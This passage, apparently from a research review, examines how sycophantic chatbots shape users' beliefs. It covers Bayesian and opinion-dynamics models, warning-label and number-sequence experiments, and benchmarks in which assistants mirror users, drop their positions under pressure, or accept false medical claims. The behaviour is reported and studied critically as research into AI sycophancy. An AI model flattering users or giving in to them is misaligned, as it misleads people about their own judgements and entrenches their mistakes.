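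Real people seem to benefit much less from a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and others had a banner above the chat throughout. One banner stated only that the chatbot was AI, another warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

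The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and rate it as less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But participants who saw them were about as convinced they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to repair the relationship, as those who saw no label. The warnings reduced how right participants felt by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and neither effect was statistically significant. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence intervals extend to about 0.20, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth detecting.

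When a simulated user trusts the bot less, it necessarily gives the bot's replies less weight. The participants trusted the bot less but did not change their conclusions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the bot may influence people by making them feel understood and cared for, a feeling the labels did not reduce. Who was right in a quarrel is also a less factual question than whether vaccines are safe, so Bayes' rule may be a poor guide to how people should have judged the quarrel.

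### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths describe a subtler kind of sycophancy. Their chatbot assumes the user's stated view is true and produces the kind of evidence one would expect to see if it were, rather than picking the most flattering fact. A user who suspects that the charge cuts traffic gets a typical selection of the reports that would exist if it did, including the occasional unfavourable one.

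Consider again the user who gives the claim a probability of 0.60. They state it with probability 0.60, and the chatbot then produces a favourable report with probability 3/5. With probability 0.40 they state the opposite, and a favourable report has a probability of 2/5. The overall chance of a favourable report is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.52. The user's belief rises to 0.692 in that case and otherwise falls to 0.50, so on average it becomes

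0.52 × 0.692 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.60

Batista and Griffiths prove that when a chatbot draws its evidence from the user's own beliefs, the user's belief stays the same on average, for any starting beliefs and any kind of evidence. Bayes' rule divides by the probability that the user assigned to seeing a particular piece of evidence. With this chatbot, that is also the actual probability of seeing it. The two probabilities therefore cancel when one averages over everything the chatbot might produce, leaving the original belief.

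Individual users nevertheless become more certain. Under the rule in this example, about 60% of users who start at 0.60 eventually become convinced of the claim and 40% of the opposite. A researcher who measured only the average belief would find no effect, even though nobody is still undecided and the evidence contained no information about real traffic.

The average does move when a chatbot always validates the user's stated view, as at π = 1 in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. The table compares the two chatbots with an impartial one in a world where the claim is false. All users start at 0.60.

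| | Chance of a favourable report | Average belief after one round | Eventually convinced of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws evidence from the user's stated view | 52% | 0.600 | 60% |
| Always validates the stated view | 60% | 0.615 | 74% |
| Impartial, claim false | 40% | 0.577 | 0% |

The difference between the first two rows is small after one round but accumulates, because a chatbot that always validates gives the majority view an extra advantage in every round. If the user starts at exactly 0.50, neither side has an advantage, and the average does not change with either chatbot.

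These figures assume that users fairly often state the view they think is less likely. Someone who is 60% sure of something probably doesn't argue for the opposite in two messages out of five. If users always stated the view they leaned toward, a chatbot that always validated it would take them from 60% to 99% sure in eleven replies, and chance would play no part.

### A test with number sequences

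Batista and Griffiths tested their theory with the guessing game described earlier, in which the sequence 2-4-6 follows the hidden rule that all three numbers are even. They recruited 557 people online. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the other two, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

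| How the chatbot chose the sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

When GPT-5.1 had no instructions on how to choose sequences, it had much the same effect as when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Participants found the rule a fifth as often as with random sequences. Random sequences probably did better than deliberate contradiction because they varied more. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 2-8-14 may switch to "equal steps", which fits the sequence but is still wrong.

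In another group, the chatbot was told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but not how to choose sequences. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the default chatbot, but each group had only about a hundred people, so the difference comes down to a handful of them. Participants' success depended on the choice of examples, and there is no sign that praise reduced it.

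Batista and Griffiths's figures suggest that the default chatbot mainly kept people from having doubts they should have had, which is a weaker effect than their conclusion that sycophancy manufactures certainty. Confidence rose by only 5.4 points with the default chatbot, and most of the difference between the groups arose because confidence fell sharply among people who saw random sequences. Homophily has a comparable effect in averaging models, where it preserves extreme views by cutting off contact that would moderate them.

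The contrast may also be somewhat exaggerated. Of the participants who saw random sequences, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The game took about five minutes, and participants had no attachment to their guesses. As Batista and Griffiths acknowledge, political or moral beliefs could be harder to shift, or chatbots could be more reluctant to challenge them.

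### How these models relate to reinforcement

In all of these models, a reply that only supports the user's view can make the user surer of it, as in the reinforcement models. The resemblance to the Baumann equation is close enough to write down. Let H be the log-odds of a belief, as in Ghosh and colleagues' model. A chatbot that always validates adds ln(1.5), or about 0.41, whenever the user states the belief, and subtracts the same amount when they state its opposite. The average change per round is

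0.41 × tanh(H/2)

This has the same form as the push in the Baumann equation, but it comes from Bayes' rule rather than from an assumption about social influence.

The equation has no term that pulls the user back toward neutral, because an ideal reasoner has no reason to become less sure without new evidence. Real users forget, get distracted and talk to other people. In this example, an almost undecided user would tend to drift back to indecision if their log-odds shrank by more than about 17% between rounds, so even modest forgetting could prevent a spiral.

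Chance can also lead two people with identical starting beliefs and identical chatbots to become certain of opposite things. It has a smaller role in the Baumann equation for one user and one assistant, where the user's starting opinion determines which way that opinion moves.

These models describe users becoming more certain rather than more extreme, but both can happen when the question is how large something is. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, give an example in which three people estimate a quantity they expect to be near zero. Their private evidence points to values of 0, 1 and 2. Each knows that their evidence is weak, so they shrink its value towards zero, to a fifth of its size, and estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4. When they share their evidence, the best estimate is 3/7, or about 0.43. Everyone correctly moves slightly beyond the most extreme original estimate,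 because three pieces of evidence together need less shrinking than one.

If a chatbot repeats the estimate of 0.4 to the person who made it, that person has learned nothing and should stay at 0.4. By the same formula, someone who mistakes the repetition for an independent finding will move to 4/6, or 0.67. Glaeser and Sunstein call people who make this kind of mistake "Credulous Bayesians", and one of their examples is taking statements at face value when the speaker only wants approval. Mirroring can therefore make a credulous user's estimate more extreme, which never happens in an averaging model.

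All of this assumes that the supporting evidence is new to the user. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment mostly supported participants' leanings. Yet those who talked to it gave more accurate answers on tasks with a correct answer than those who did not, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were more confident that they had decided well. One possible reason is that participants had already thought of many of the supporting arguments, since these were why they leaned that way. An ideal reasoner doesn't count the same argument twice, so a few new objections could outweigh a larger number of familiar reasons to agree.

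## How a private dialogue differs from a social network

In the network models, people choose whom to listen to, influence one another and hear from many others. A private conversation with a chatbot has none of these features. Millions of users also share the same model, which can always generate more text. Some of these differences strengthen the feedback and some weaken it. For others, the effect depends on whether users treat a reply as a position to move towards or as a push further in one direction.

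### Finding someone who agrees

People with unusual opinions may struggle to find others who share them. Suppose that, in the Baumann model, one person's opinion is 0.1 away from yours and 100 other people's opinions are 1 away. You choose to contact the similar person 9% of the time if homophily is moderate (β = 1) and 91% of the time if it is strong (β = 3). A mirroring assistant agrees with you every time, however rare your opinion is.

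A chatbot that always agrees with its user strengthens the feedback in models where agreement pushes people further in the direction they already lean, most of all for people whose friends would disagree with them. In models where people move toward the average of the views they hear, a chatbot that exactly matches the user's view is less dangerous than a group of like-minded people, because such a group usually includes someone more extreme to move toward.

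This kind of one-sidedness is hard to spot in a single message. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that every post in a feed may be acceptable while the feed as a whole stays narrow. Similarly, a chatbot could give a user a sensible argument every evening for restricting cars and never give one against.

Users can also choose an assistant for its opinions, much as they choose friends. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes custom versions of ChatGPT that its author set up to express neoliberal or MAGA views without pushback. These chatbots resemble the stubborn extremists in the averaging models more than they resemble a sycophant.

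### A partner without a lasting opinion

Two friends can radicalise each other, since each influences the other more as their own opinion becomes more extreme. An assistant that has no opinion of its own and mirrors the user's can have the same effect. If two friends start with the same opinion and listen only to each other, their opinions stay equal, so in the Baumann equation each friend's opinion changes exactly as a user's does with a mirroring assistant.

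A friend and a mirroring assistant have different effects when the user has doubts. Suppose K and α are both 3, and the user and a friend have both reached an opinion of 3. The user then reads something that moves them to −0.1, just onto the other side. The friend still pushes hard in the old direction, and both eventually return to 3. A mirroring assistant follows the user to −0.1 and begins supporting the other side, and the user ends up at −3. An assistant with no lasting opinion makes the user just as extreme as the friend does, but it makes the user's choice of side much less stable.

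Memory that outlasts a conversation makes an assistant more like the friend. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants that keep a record of their users' values. At each step, the record moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's current values, and the user's values move a fraction c of the way toward the record. With the default λ of 0.1, the record takes about seven steps to reflect half of a sudden change in the user's values.

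This is an averaging rule, and the record contains only what the user used to value. The assistant therefore holds users back and never drives them to new extremes. In the model, users also learn from circumstances that change over time, such as new technology. If circumstances change at a steady speed v and users learn from them at a rate w, users eventually trail behind by

(v/w) × (1 + c/λ)

By default, c and λ are equal, so the assistant doubles the lag. If the record updated five times as fast, the assistant would increase the lag by only 20%.

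Tomašev and colleagues model sycophancy as hiding how outdated the record of a user's values has become. With their default settings and a gap of 0.5 between the record and the user's values, the user would rely on the assistant 29% of the time if they could see the gap clearly, and 78% of the time if sycophancy hid 80% of the gap's effect on their judgement. But in the model, the record influences users equally strongly however often they use the assistant. The model therefore cannot show whether sycophancy increases an assistant's influence by keeping people talking to it.

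### Other voices

Starnini and colleagues cite classic experiments on conformity in which a single dissenter greatly reduced a majority's influence. A private chat has no third person to dissent, which strengthens the feedback while the conversation lasts. If people in groups adopt stronger views partly to stay ahead of the others, as the social-comparison account holds, a private chat lacks that incentive because nobody else is watching.

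The user also talks to people outside the chat. Suppose a user whose opinion starts at 0.3 divides their attention between an assistant that mirrors their opinion and a friend whose opinion stays at −0.3. With K and α both set to 3, the Baumann equation gives these results.

| Friend's share of the user's attention | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's eventual opinion | 3.00 | 1.97 | 0.93 | −2.57 |

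A friend with a small share of the user's attention makes the user less extreme. If that share exceeds about 43%, the user switches to the friend's side. The assistant then mirrors the user's new view, and the user ends up far more opposed to their original view than the friend is.

Friends don't help correct a user's mistake if they share it. In the network of chatbot users that Ghosh and colleagues simulated, ordinary contacts only pull people toward the group's average. The population kept its false belief until the researchers turned a few of its best-connected members into well-informed "teachers". For a fixed product of the teachers' share of all connections and their learning speed, a few fast learners worked better than many slow ones. This holds if the teachers themselves start out sufficiently convinced of the false belief.

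However, the model makes it too easy for the teachers to succeed. They grow more certain of the truth at a constant rate forever, and their pull on others grows with the distance between them, so any teachers would succeed given enough time. Real friends do not become endlessly more persuasive, and they may not know the truth. Starnini and colleagues also describe a British experiment in which people discussed immigration over Zoom. Opinions became more extreme in groups whose members shared a political ideology, so a user's social life can add to a chatbot's effect as well as counteract it.

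The balance between the chatbot and other people may change. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) raises the concern that attachment to chatbots reduces contact with the people who would otherwise support the user. This would move the user left in the table above, toward the larger numbers.

### One model, millions of users

Two people in different cities probably have different friends, but they may well use the same chatbot. If its answers favour certain views regardless of who is using it, they will push both people towards those views.

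*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested for such leanings by having nine language models from five families draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. The researchers told the models to preserve the meaning of the original, then scored how strongly each text supported or opposed the topic. On most topics, the edits shifted the opinions expressed in a consistent direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies had largely similar leanings, so switching chatbots might do little to avoid them.

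An assistant can mirror the user and still have a leaning. Suppose its reply is a weighted average of the user's opinion (80%) and a fixed opinion of 0.5 (20%). In the averaging model with an anchor, using the same weights as before, a supporter who starts at 0.3 settles at 0.33 and an opponent who starts at −0.3 settles at −0.17. They move closer together, and their average shifts toward 0.5.

In the Baumann equation, with K and α at 3, the same replies drive the two users to opposite extremes. The replies' leaning affects the outcome only for people near the middle. Opponents milder than about −0.15 become extreme supporters, and stronger opponents become extreme opponents.

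A shared leaning can come from a company's instructions as well as from training. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. They gave it 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. Its explanations supported posts on both sides more often than they opposed them, but the rate of support was an estimated 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts. The researchers traced most of the difference to one instruction, to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives. When they removed it, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

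Other researchers worry that people's expression, as well as their opinions, will become more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models favour common patterns of language and thought, which their users then adopt. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model of writing style, that personalisation can preserve differences between authors. Applied to opinions, personalisation might keep users from converging but also make an assistant more sycophantic.

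### An endless supply of arguments

In Mäs and Flache's argument model, a chatbot could shift someone's opinion further than a friend could because it can supply more arguments. Someone with two arguments for the restrictions on cars and one against starts with an opinion of 0.33. Three new supporting arguments from a friend raise this to 0.67, and 20 from a chatbot raise it to 0.91. If the person can remember only a few arguments, the new ones will eventually replace the opposing one, and the opinion will reach 1.

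How one-sided the arguments are matters more than how many there are. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, so about 62% of its arguments were supportive. In the argument model, a long conversation with this chatbot would bring a user to an opinion of about 0.24, which is milder than the 0.33 in the example. An endless supply of arguments can therefore moderate a user who already knows mostly one side. This fits the experiment, in which the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations.

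The model counts every argument equally, but a chatbot's twentieth argument for a policy may be a rewording of its third, and users may notice.

### Many private loops

Suppose everyone in a population talks only to an assistant that mirrors their views. If users average their opinion with the assistant's, no one's opinion changes. If they follow the Baumann equation with K and α at 3, everyone ends at 3 or −3, depending on which side of zero they started. In the network version, the same value of α without homophily put everyone on one side. Private dialogues therefore create two camps without homophily, and neither camp can absorb the other because their members never influence each other.

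A survey that measured extremity would detect this split, but even one that recorded the full distribution of opinions could miss other changes. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) models a large population of users who follow the averaging rule with an anchor and don't interact with one another. A recommender occasionally shows a random item and otherwise repeats whichever past item got the best response. Users respond best to items close to their own opinion.

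The clearest case is a recommender that picks one random item for each user and never tries another. Each user then settles at

h × starting opinion + (1 − h) × recommended position

where h is A/(A + R), the anchor's weight as a share of the combined weight of the anchor and the recommendations. Suppose the starting opinions and the recommendations have the same bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the final spread of opinions with the typical (root-mean-square) distance that individuals move.

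| Anchor's share (h) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final standard deviation of opinions | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Typical individual change | 0 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.41 |

In the first and last columns, the population looks exactly the same before and after. Nobody in the first column has changed their mind. In the last, everyone has adopted the position of a random item, but the changes in each direction cancel out.

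Lanzetti and colleagues found a similar mismatch in simulations where the recommender kept trying new items. With weak anchors, the settings that most changed individuals' opinions were often the ones that least changed the overall distribution. The mismatch faded as anchors became stronger. Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly to detect such individual changes, because comparing surveys of different people could miss them.

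A sycophantic chatbot would produce less of this shuffling than a random recommender, because its replies depend on what the user already thinks. But in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who started with the same beliefs still reached opposite conclusions by chance.

### When AI edits what people tell each other

Besides talking with chatbots privately, people use them to write to one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues add this to the Friedkin–Johnsen model by having AI edit people's opinions before others see them. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and a is again the weight of the anchor. In the simplest version, the edit turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, which moves it part of the way toward a fixed position ν. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes their mind.

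A small bias can grow as it passes through the network. If AI makes Ana's post slightly more favourable, Ben's opinion shifts a little after he reads it. When Ben writes a post of his own, AI shifts it again before Carol reads it. If everyone has the same anchor and the influence that people exert and receive is balanced, the final shift in the average opinion equals the effect of editing everyone's starting opinion once, multiplied by

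(1 − a) / (a + (1 − a)(1 − m))

If each edit covers a tenth of the distance to ν, m is 0.9 and the multiplier is 0.9 for people with an anchor of 0.5, 1.9 for an anchor of 0.3 and 4.7 for an anchor of 0.1. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, in which 60% of users had AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

This kind of amplification moves the average opinion, but all opinions stay within the range covered by the starting opinions and ν. It depends on a bias that is the same for everyone. If AI instead made supporters' posts more supportive and opponents' posts more opposed by equal amounts, the effects on the average of a balanced population would largely cancel, though they could still drive the two sides apart.

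Few experiments have studied networks that contain both people and AI. In preliminary results from *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), a mixed network ended up less polarised than the others tested, and its neighbouring participants agreed with each other most. The wording of the AI participants' instructions may have influenced these results.

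### If opposing views repel people

In the models described so far, hearing opposing views makes people more moderate or wins them over to the other side. Some other models assume that people move further away from views very different from their own. This reverses the usual concern about echo chambers, because exposure to opposing views, rather than isolation from them, can then make people more extreme.

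In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, Araújo (2026) simulated 200 people with opinions between −1 and 1. They influenced others nearby and also saw posts from ten people at a time on a social media platform. A post moved the reader toward its author if their opinions were less than 0.3 apart, had no effect between 0.3 and 0.9, and pushed the reader away beyond 0.9.

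Araújo compared a platform that mostly showed similar opinions, one that ignored opinions, and one that favoured controversial posts, about 0.8 away from the reader's view. Polarisation, measured by the variance of opinions, reaches its maximum of 1 when half the population is at each end of the scale. It reached 0.66 when the platform favoured similarity, 0.98 when it ignored opinions and 0.89 when it favoured controversy. Without repulsion, ignoring opinions helped people's views converge, while favouring similarity kept people in separate groups.

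The reversal follows from how often people see the other camp. Once two equal camps have formed at y and −y, far enough apart to repel each other, they move outward at a rate of about

0.48 × p × y

where p is the share of posts that come from the other camp. The camps form at about 0.6 and −0.6. If the platform ignores opinions, p is 0.5, and the camps reach the ends of the scale in about 2 units of time. If it favours similarity, p starts at only 0.008 and shrinks as the camps separate, so the same journey takes about 850 units. The simulations lasted 80. Favouring similarity therefore delays radicalisation in this model without preventing it.

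In Araújo's model, two people with identical opinions have no effect on each other. The model therefore leaves out the effect of agreement, which is the mechanism that might make a mirroring chatbot dangerous. So it would be a mistake to conclude from the model that a sycophantic chatbot protects its users because it hides opposing views even more thoroughly than a social network does.

The evidence for repulsion is also weak. Araújo cites a field experiment in which Republicans who saw liberal posts on Twitter for a month became more conservative, but the change among Democrats was not statistically significant. A long-term study that supports repulsion was about teenagers' taste in clothes. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* reports laboratory experiments in which people generally moved toward the opinions they saw. Starnini and colleagues report that a follow-up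 found weak signs of repulsion, and only when people disagreed strongly and also differed in ideology.

Disagreement from a chatbot may be easier to accept than disagreement from a political opponent. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If people always moved away from views far from their own, those conversations should have strengthened the beliefs.

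### What the models leave out

Each of the main differences between a dialogue and a network appears in at least one model. A reply that depends on the user's current opinion represents an assistant that agrees with everyone, and a slowly updated record represents its memory. Extra contacts can represent friends, a fixed position can represent a shared leaning, and a list of arguments can represent what the chatbot is able to add. None of the models described here combines all of these features, though they could easily interact. For example, a shared leaning might matter more for people with few friends to contradict it.

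The lack of an audience is harder to include in these models, which mostly treat the opinion people express as the one they hold. In a private chat, someone might try out an extreme idea that they would never defend in front of friends. An assistant that mirrors the idea could be responding to a view the user does not hold. The user might then adopt the view or soon lose interest in it.

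## How assistants respond to users' opinions

Besides mirroring or amplifying a user's opinion, an assistant can give the same reply whatever the user thinks. In studies where real or simulated users argue with chatbots, most chatbots move toward the user's position, although a few barely move. None of the studies described here measures whether chatbots move past the user's position.

### A chatbot told to disagree

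Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tracked the opinions of both the user and the chatbot in a conversation. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each of them one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to argue against the participant's view. For one of these groups, the chatbot also received personal details, including the participant's age, occupation and reasons for their opinion. A control group read a fixed opposing statement instead.

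Participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and the researchers had the chatbot rate its own agreement afterwards. The table gives the results on a five-point scale. The changes are average sizes, regardless of direction.

| | Change in the person | Change in the chatbot | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 | – | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
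| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

People who debated with a chatbot changed their opinions only slightly more than people who read a statement, and the differences were not statistically significant. The chatbot's stated position shifted much more, toward the participant's. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot was personalised, but the evidence for this is weak. Judging by the spread of the results, a difference this large between the personalised and non-personalised chatbots would arise by chance about one time in ten.

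The chatbot started on the opposite side from the user, so moving toward the user made its position milder, but on average it did not change sides. The gain of its replies went from clearly negative to closer to zero.

Personal stories changed the chatbot's stance 40% of the time, about as often as logical arguments (41%) and emotional appeals (40%), although the paper singles them out as especially likely to do so. Both sides changed their stance less often as the conversations went on.

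Participants noticed only part of the chatbot's shift. With both measures on the same scale, they perceived about two-thirds of the measured narrowing with the standard chatbot and about three-quarters with the personalised one. Someone who misses the shift may mistake the chatbot's eventual agreement for an independent judgement. The same mistake misleads the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model.

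### Assistants under pressure to take a side

Chatbots usually aren't instructed to oppose the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 default assistants on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, from abortion to pension reform. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. In half of the conversations, the user kept pressing the assistant for its opinion. In the other half, the user never asked for it, but argued for their own side with growing intensity.

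After five turns, another language model classified the assistant's last reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it, staying neutral or refusing to engage. An assistant counted as sycophantic on a topic if it sided with the supporter in one conversation and with the opponent in another.

| Share of topics with a sycophantic result | User asks for an opinion | User argues |
|---|---|---|
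| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Median of all 13 | 50% | 79% |

The paper says debate triggers sycophancy two to three times as often as direct questions, but the medians differ by a factor of only 1.6. The differences between models are more striking. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 mostly kept their positions, and Haiku argued against both the supporter and the opponent on about a fifth of the topics. Language models therefore do not inevitably side with every user.

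To see how replies changed, Nogueira and colleagues had the judge assess every turn in a sample of 300 conversations. Where the user had taken a side, 44% of conversations began with a reply that did not match the user's side and ended with one that did. In many of the others, the assistant sided with the user from the start. When users asked for an opinion, the share of replies on their side rose from 22% in the first turn to 71% in the fifth. In debates, it rose from 41% to 78%, so 59% of first replies did not yet side with the user, although the researchers call the sycophancy in debates instant.

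Some of the assistants may have shared the user's view from the start. To account for this, the researchers ran a further test on topics where the assistant had taken a definite position with an undecided user. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the other side, it reversed the assistant's position in 71% of conversations, while two weaker models did so in 59%. On topics where the assistant started out neutral, all three succeeded in 77% to 84% of conversations. An assistant without a position of its own therefore seems to adopt the user's, even if the user argues badly.

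Assistants give in to users less often on questions of fact. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) asked five open-weight models 500 medical questions, then challenged their correct answers with a false claim. The models gave in 7.0% of the time, ranging from 0.4% to 14.1% by model. When the false claim was part of the original question, they endorsed it only 2.5% of the time.

The models gave in more often to users who claimed to be physicians. Surprisingly, they gave in less often when the challenge cited invented sources, apparently because they examined such challenges more closely. But these users challenged the model only once, whereas Nogueira's simulated users kept pressing for five turns, so the subject matter may explain only part of the difference.

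### What the assistant knows about the user

Developers can give a chatbot what a user has told it over weeks of use, either as the full conversation history or as a memory profile, a short summary of the user. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of everyday conversations with GPT-4.1 Mini from 38 American students, who made an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

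| | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a summary of the conversations had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversations themselves. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and that instruction may matter more than the information in the summary. Some of the increase was unrelated to the user. When the researchers replaced the student's history with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

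These requests concerned personal conduct. To test political topics, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain a policy the US government could adopt on issues such as immigration, with and without a student's history. The students used a four-point scale to rate how similar each explanation was to their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference to these ratings, but it did when the model could infer the student's politics. For each one-point increase in the accuracy of that inference, on a five-point scale, the similarity rating rose by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

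An assistant can mirror only opinions it knows or can guess, so a user's influence on it may grow over weeks of use, even if each conversation is short. Guesses about students' opinions were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students with Claude Sonnet 4 and 71% with GPT-4.1 Mini, although few of the conversations were about politics.

### Is the gain ever above 1?

None of these studies can establish whether assistants mirror users' opinions or amplify them. Nogueira and colleagues recorded which side a reply took but not how strongly, so replies with opinion values of 0.2 and 0.9 would both count as agreement. Students in Jain and colleagues' study rated how close an explanation was to their own view, so an amplifying reply would score lower than a mirroring one. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot started on the opposite side from the user and moved toward them, which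 could lead it to mirror the user's opinion, but it would have to move past the user's position to amplify it.

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,400 series of dialogues, each covering 10 to 50 sessions. It records the user's opinions as numbers from −1 to 1, a scale that would suit the purpose. The paper also includes a diagram of a loop in which the model amplifies the user's beliefs from session to session. But its measures compare the user's opinions with the assistant's estimate of them, so they test whether the assistant keeps track of what the user thinks, which it could do perfectly while disagreeing.

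The closest thing to a measurement may be a simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, who scored the chatbot and the simulated user for paranoia on the same ten-point scale. If their coefficient of 0.45 is read as points on that scale, the chatbot's score moved 0.45 points in the same direction for each one-point change in the user's. This would be weaker than mirroring, but the simulation used only one small model talking to a copy of itself.

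Even a study that measured the strength of replies could easily mistake a fixed leaning for amplification. Suppose the assistant's reply is

b = c + kx

where x is the user's opinion, c is a leaning that is the same for everyone, and k is how much the reply changes with the user's opinion. The gain is then k + c/x. An assistant that replies at 0.5 to everybody has a gain of 2.5 with a user at 0.2, although it ignores what the user thinks.

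Researchers could separate how strongly an assistant's replies vary with the user's opinion (k) from the assistant's own fixed leaning by comparing its replies to a supporter and an equally strong opponent. If a supporter at 0.2 gets a reply at 0.6 and an opponent at −0.2 gets one at 0.2, then k is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.2), or 1. The supporter's gain is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, but the assistant is only mirroring the user's opinion and adding a fixed leaning of 0.4. In the averaging model, the leaning shifts where the user's opinion settles, but only k determines whether runaway feedback is possible.

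This gap in the evidence matters less if each reply moves users further in the direction it favours, because the mild agreement these studies do show could then be enough to make users more extreme.

### Simulated users and real ones

Many of these tests rely on language models to play the user. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment, playing each person from a profile. Another model scored both the users' and the assistants' messages for sycophancy from 1 to 10. For users, this meant praising the assistant excessively, agreeing without good reason or seeking validation.

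Real users were rarely sycophantic, with an average sycophancy score of 1.18, compared with 3.41 for simulated users. Real users' scores rose only gradually during a conversation, while simulated users' scores jumped after the assistant's first reply and kept rising.

The researchers also estimated how one side's sycophancy affected the other's next message, taking into account how sycophantic each side had already been.

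| Effect of one extra point of sycophancy | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's score on the user's next score | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| User's score on the assistant's next score | +0.151 | −0.084 |

With real users, each side's sycophancy increased the other's, but with simulated users, the assistant became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A simulation can therefore be wrong even about whether a user's sycophancy increases or decreases the assistant's.

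In Kirk and colleagues' data from real users, the feedback was positive but very weak. One extra point on the assistant's sycophancy score adds 0.057 to the user's next score, which adds 0.057 × 0.151, or about 0.009, to the assistant's. The corresponding product in Dohnány and colleagues' simulation, which measured paranoia, is 0.17. Feedback as weak as Kirk and colleagues found could make sycophancy keep growing only if it hardly faded by itself from one message to the next. However, their study scored sycophancy rather than opinions, used fairly small models, and covered conversations that typically lasted about five turns.

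These results are a reason to treat the 44% figure with caution. Nogueira's simulated users followed instructions to argue harder and harder, which most people probably don't do. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, simulated users wrote longer and more polished messages than real people, avoided politically sensitive topics that real people raised, and drew replies that were 0.41 points more sycophantic. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may imitate people better, but tests with simulated users are more useful for comparing assistants with one another than for estimating how often an assistant gives in to real people.

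### The slower loop through training

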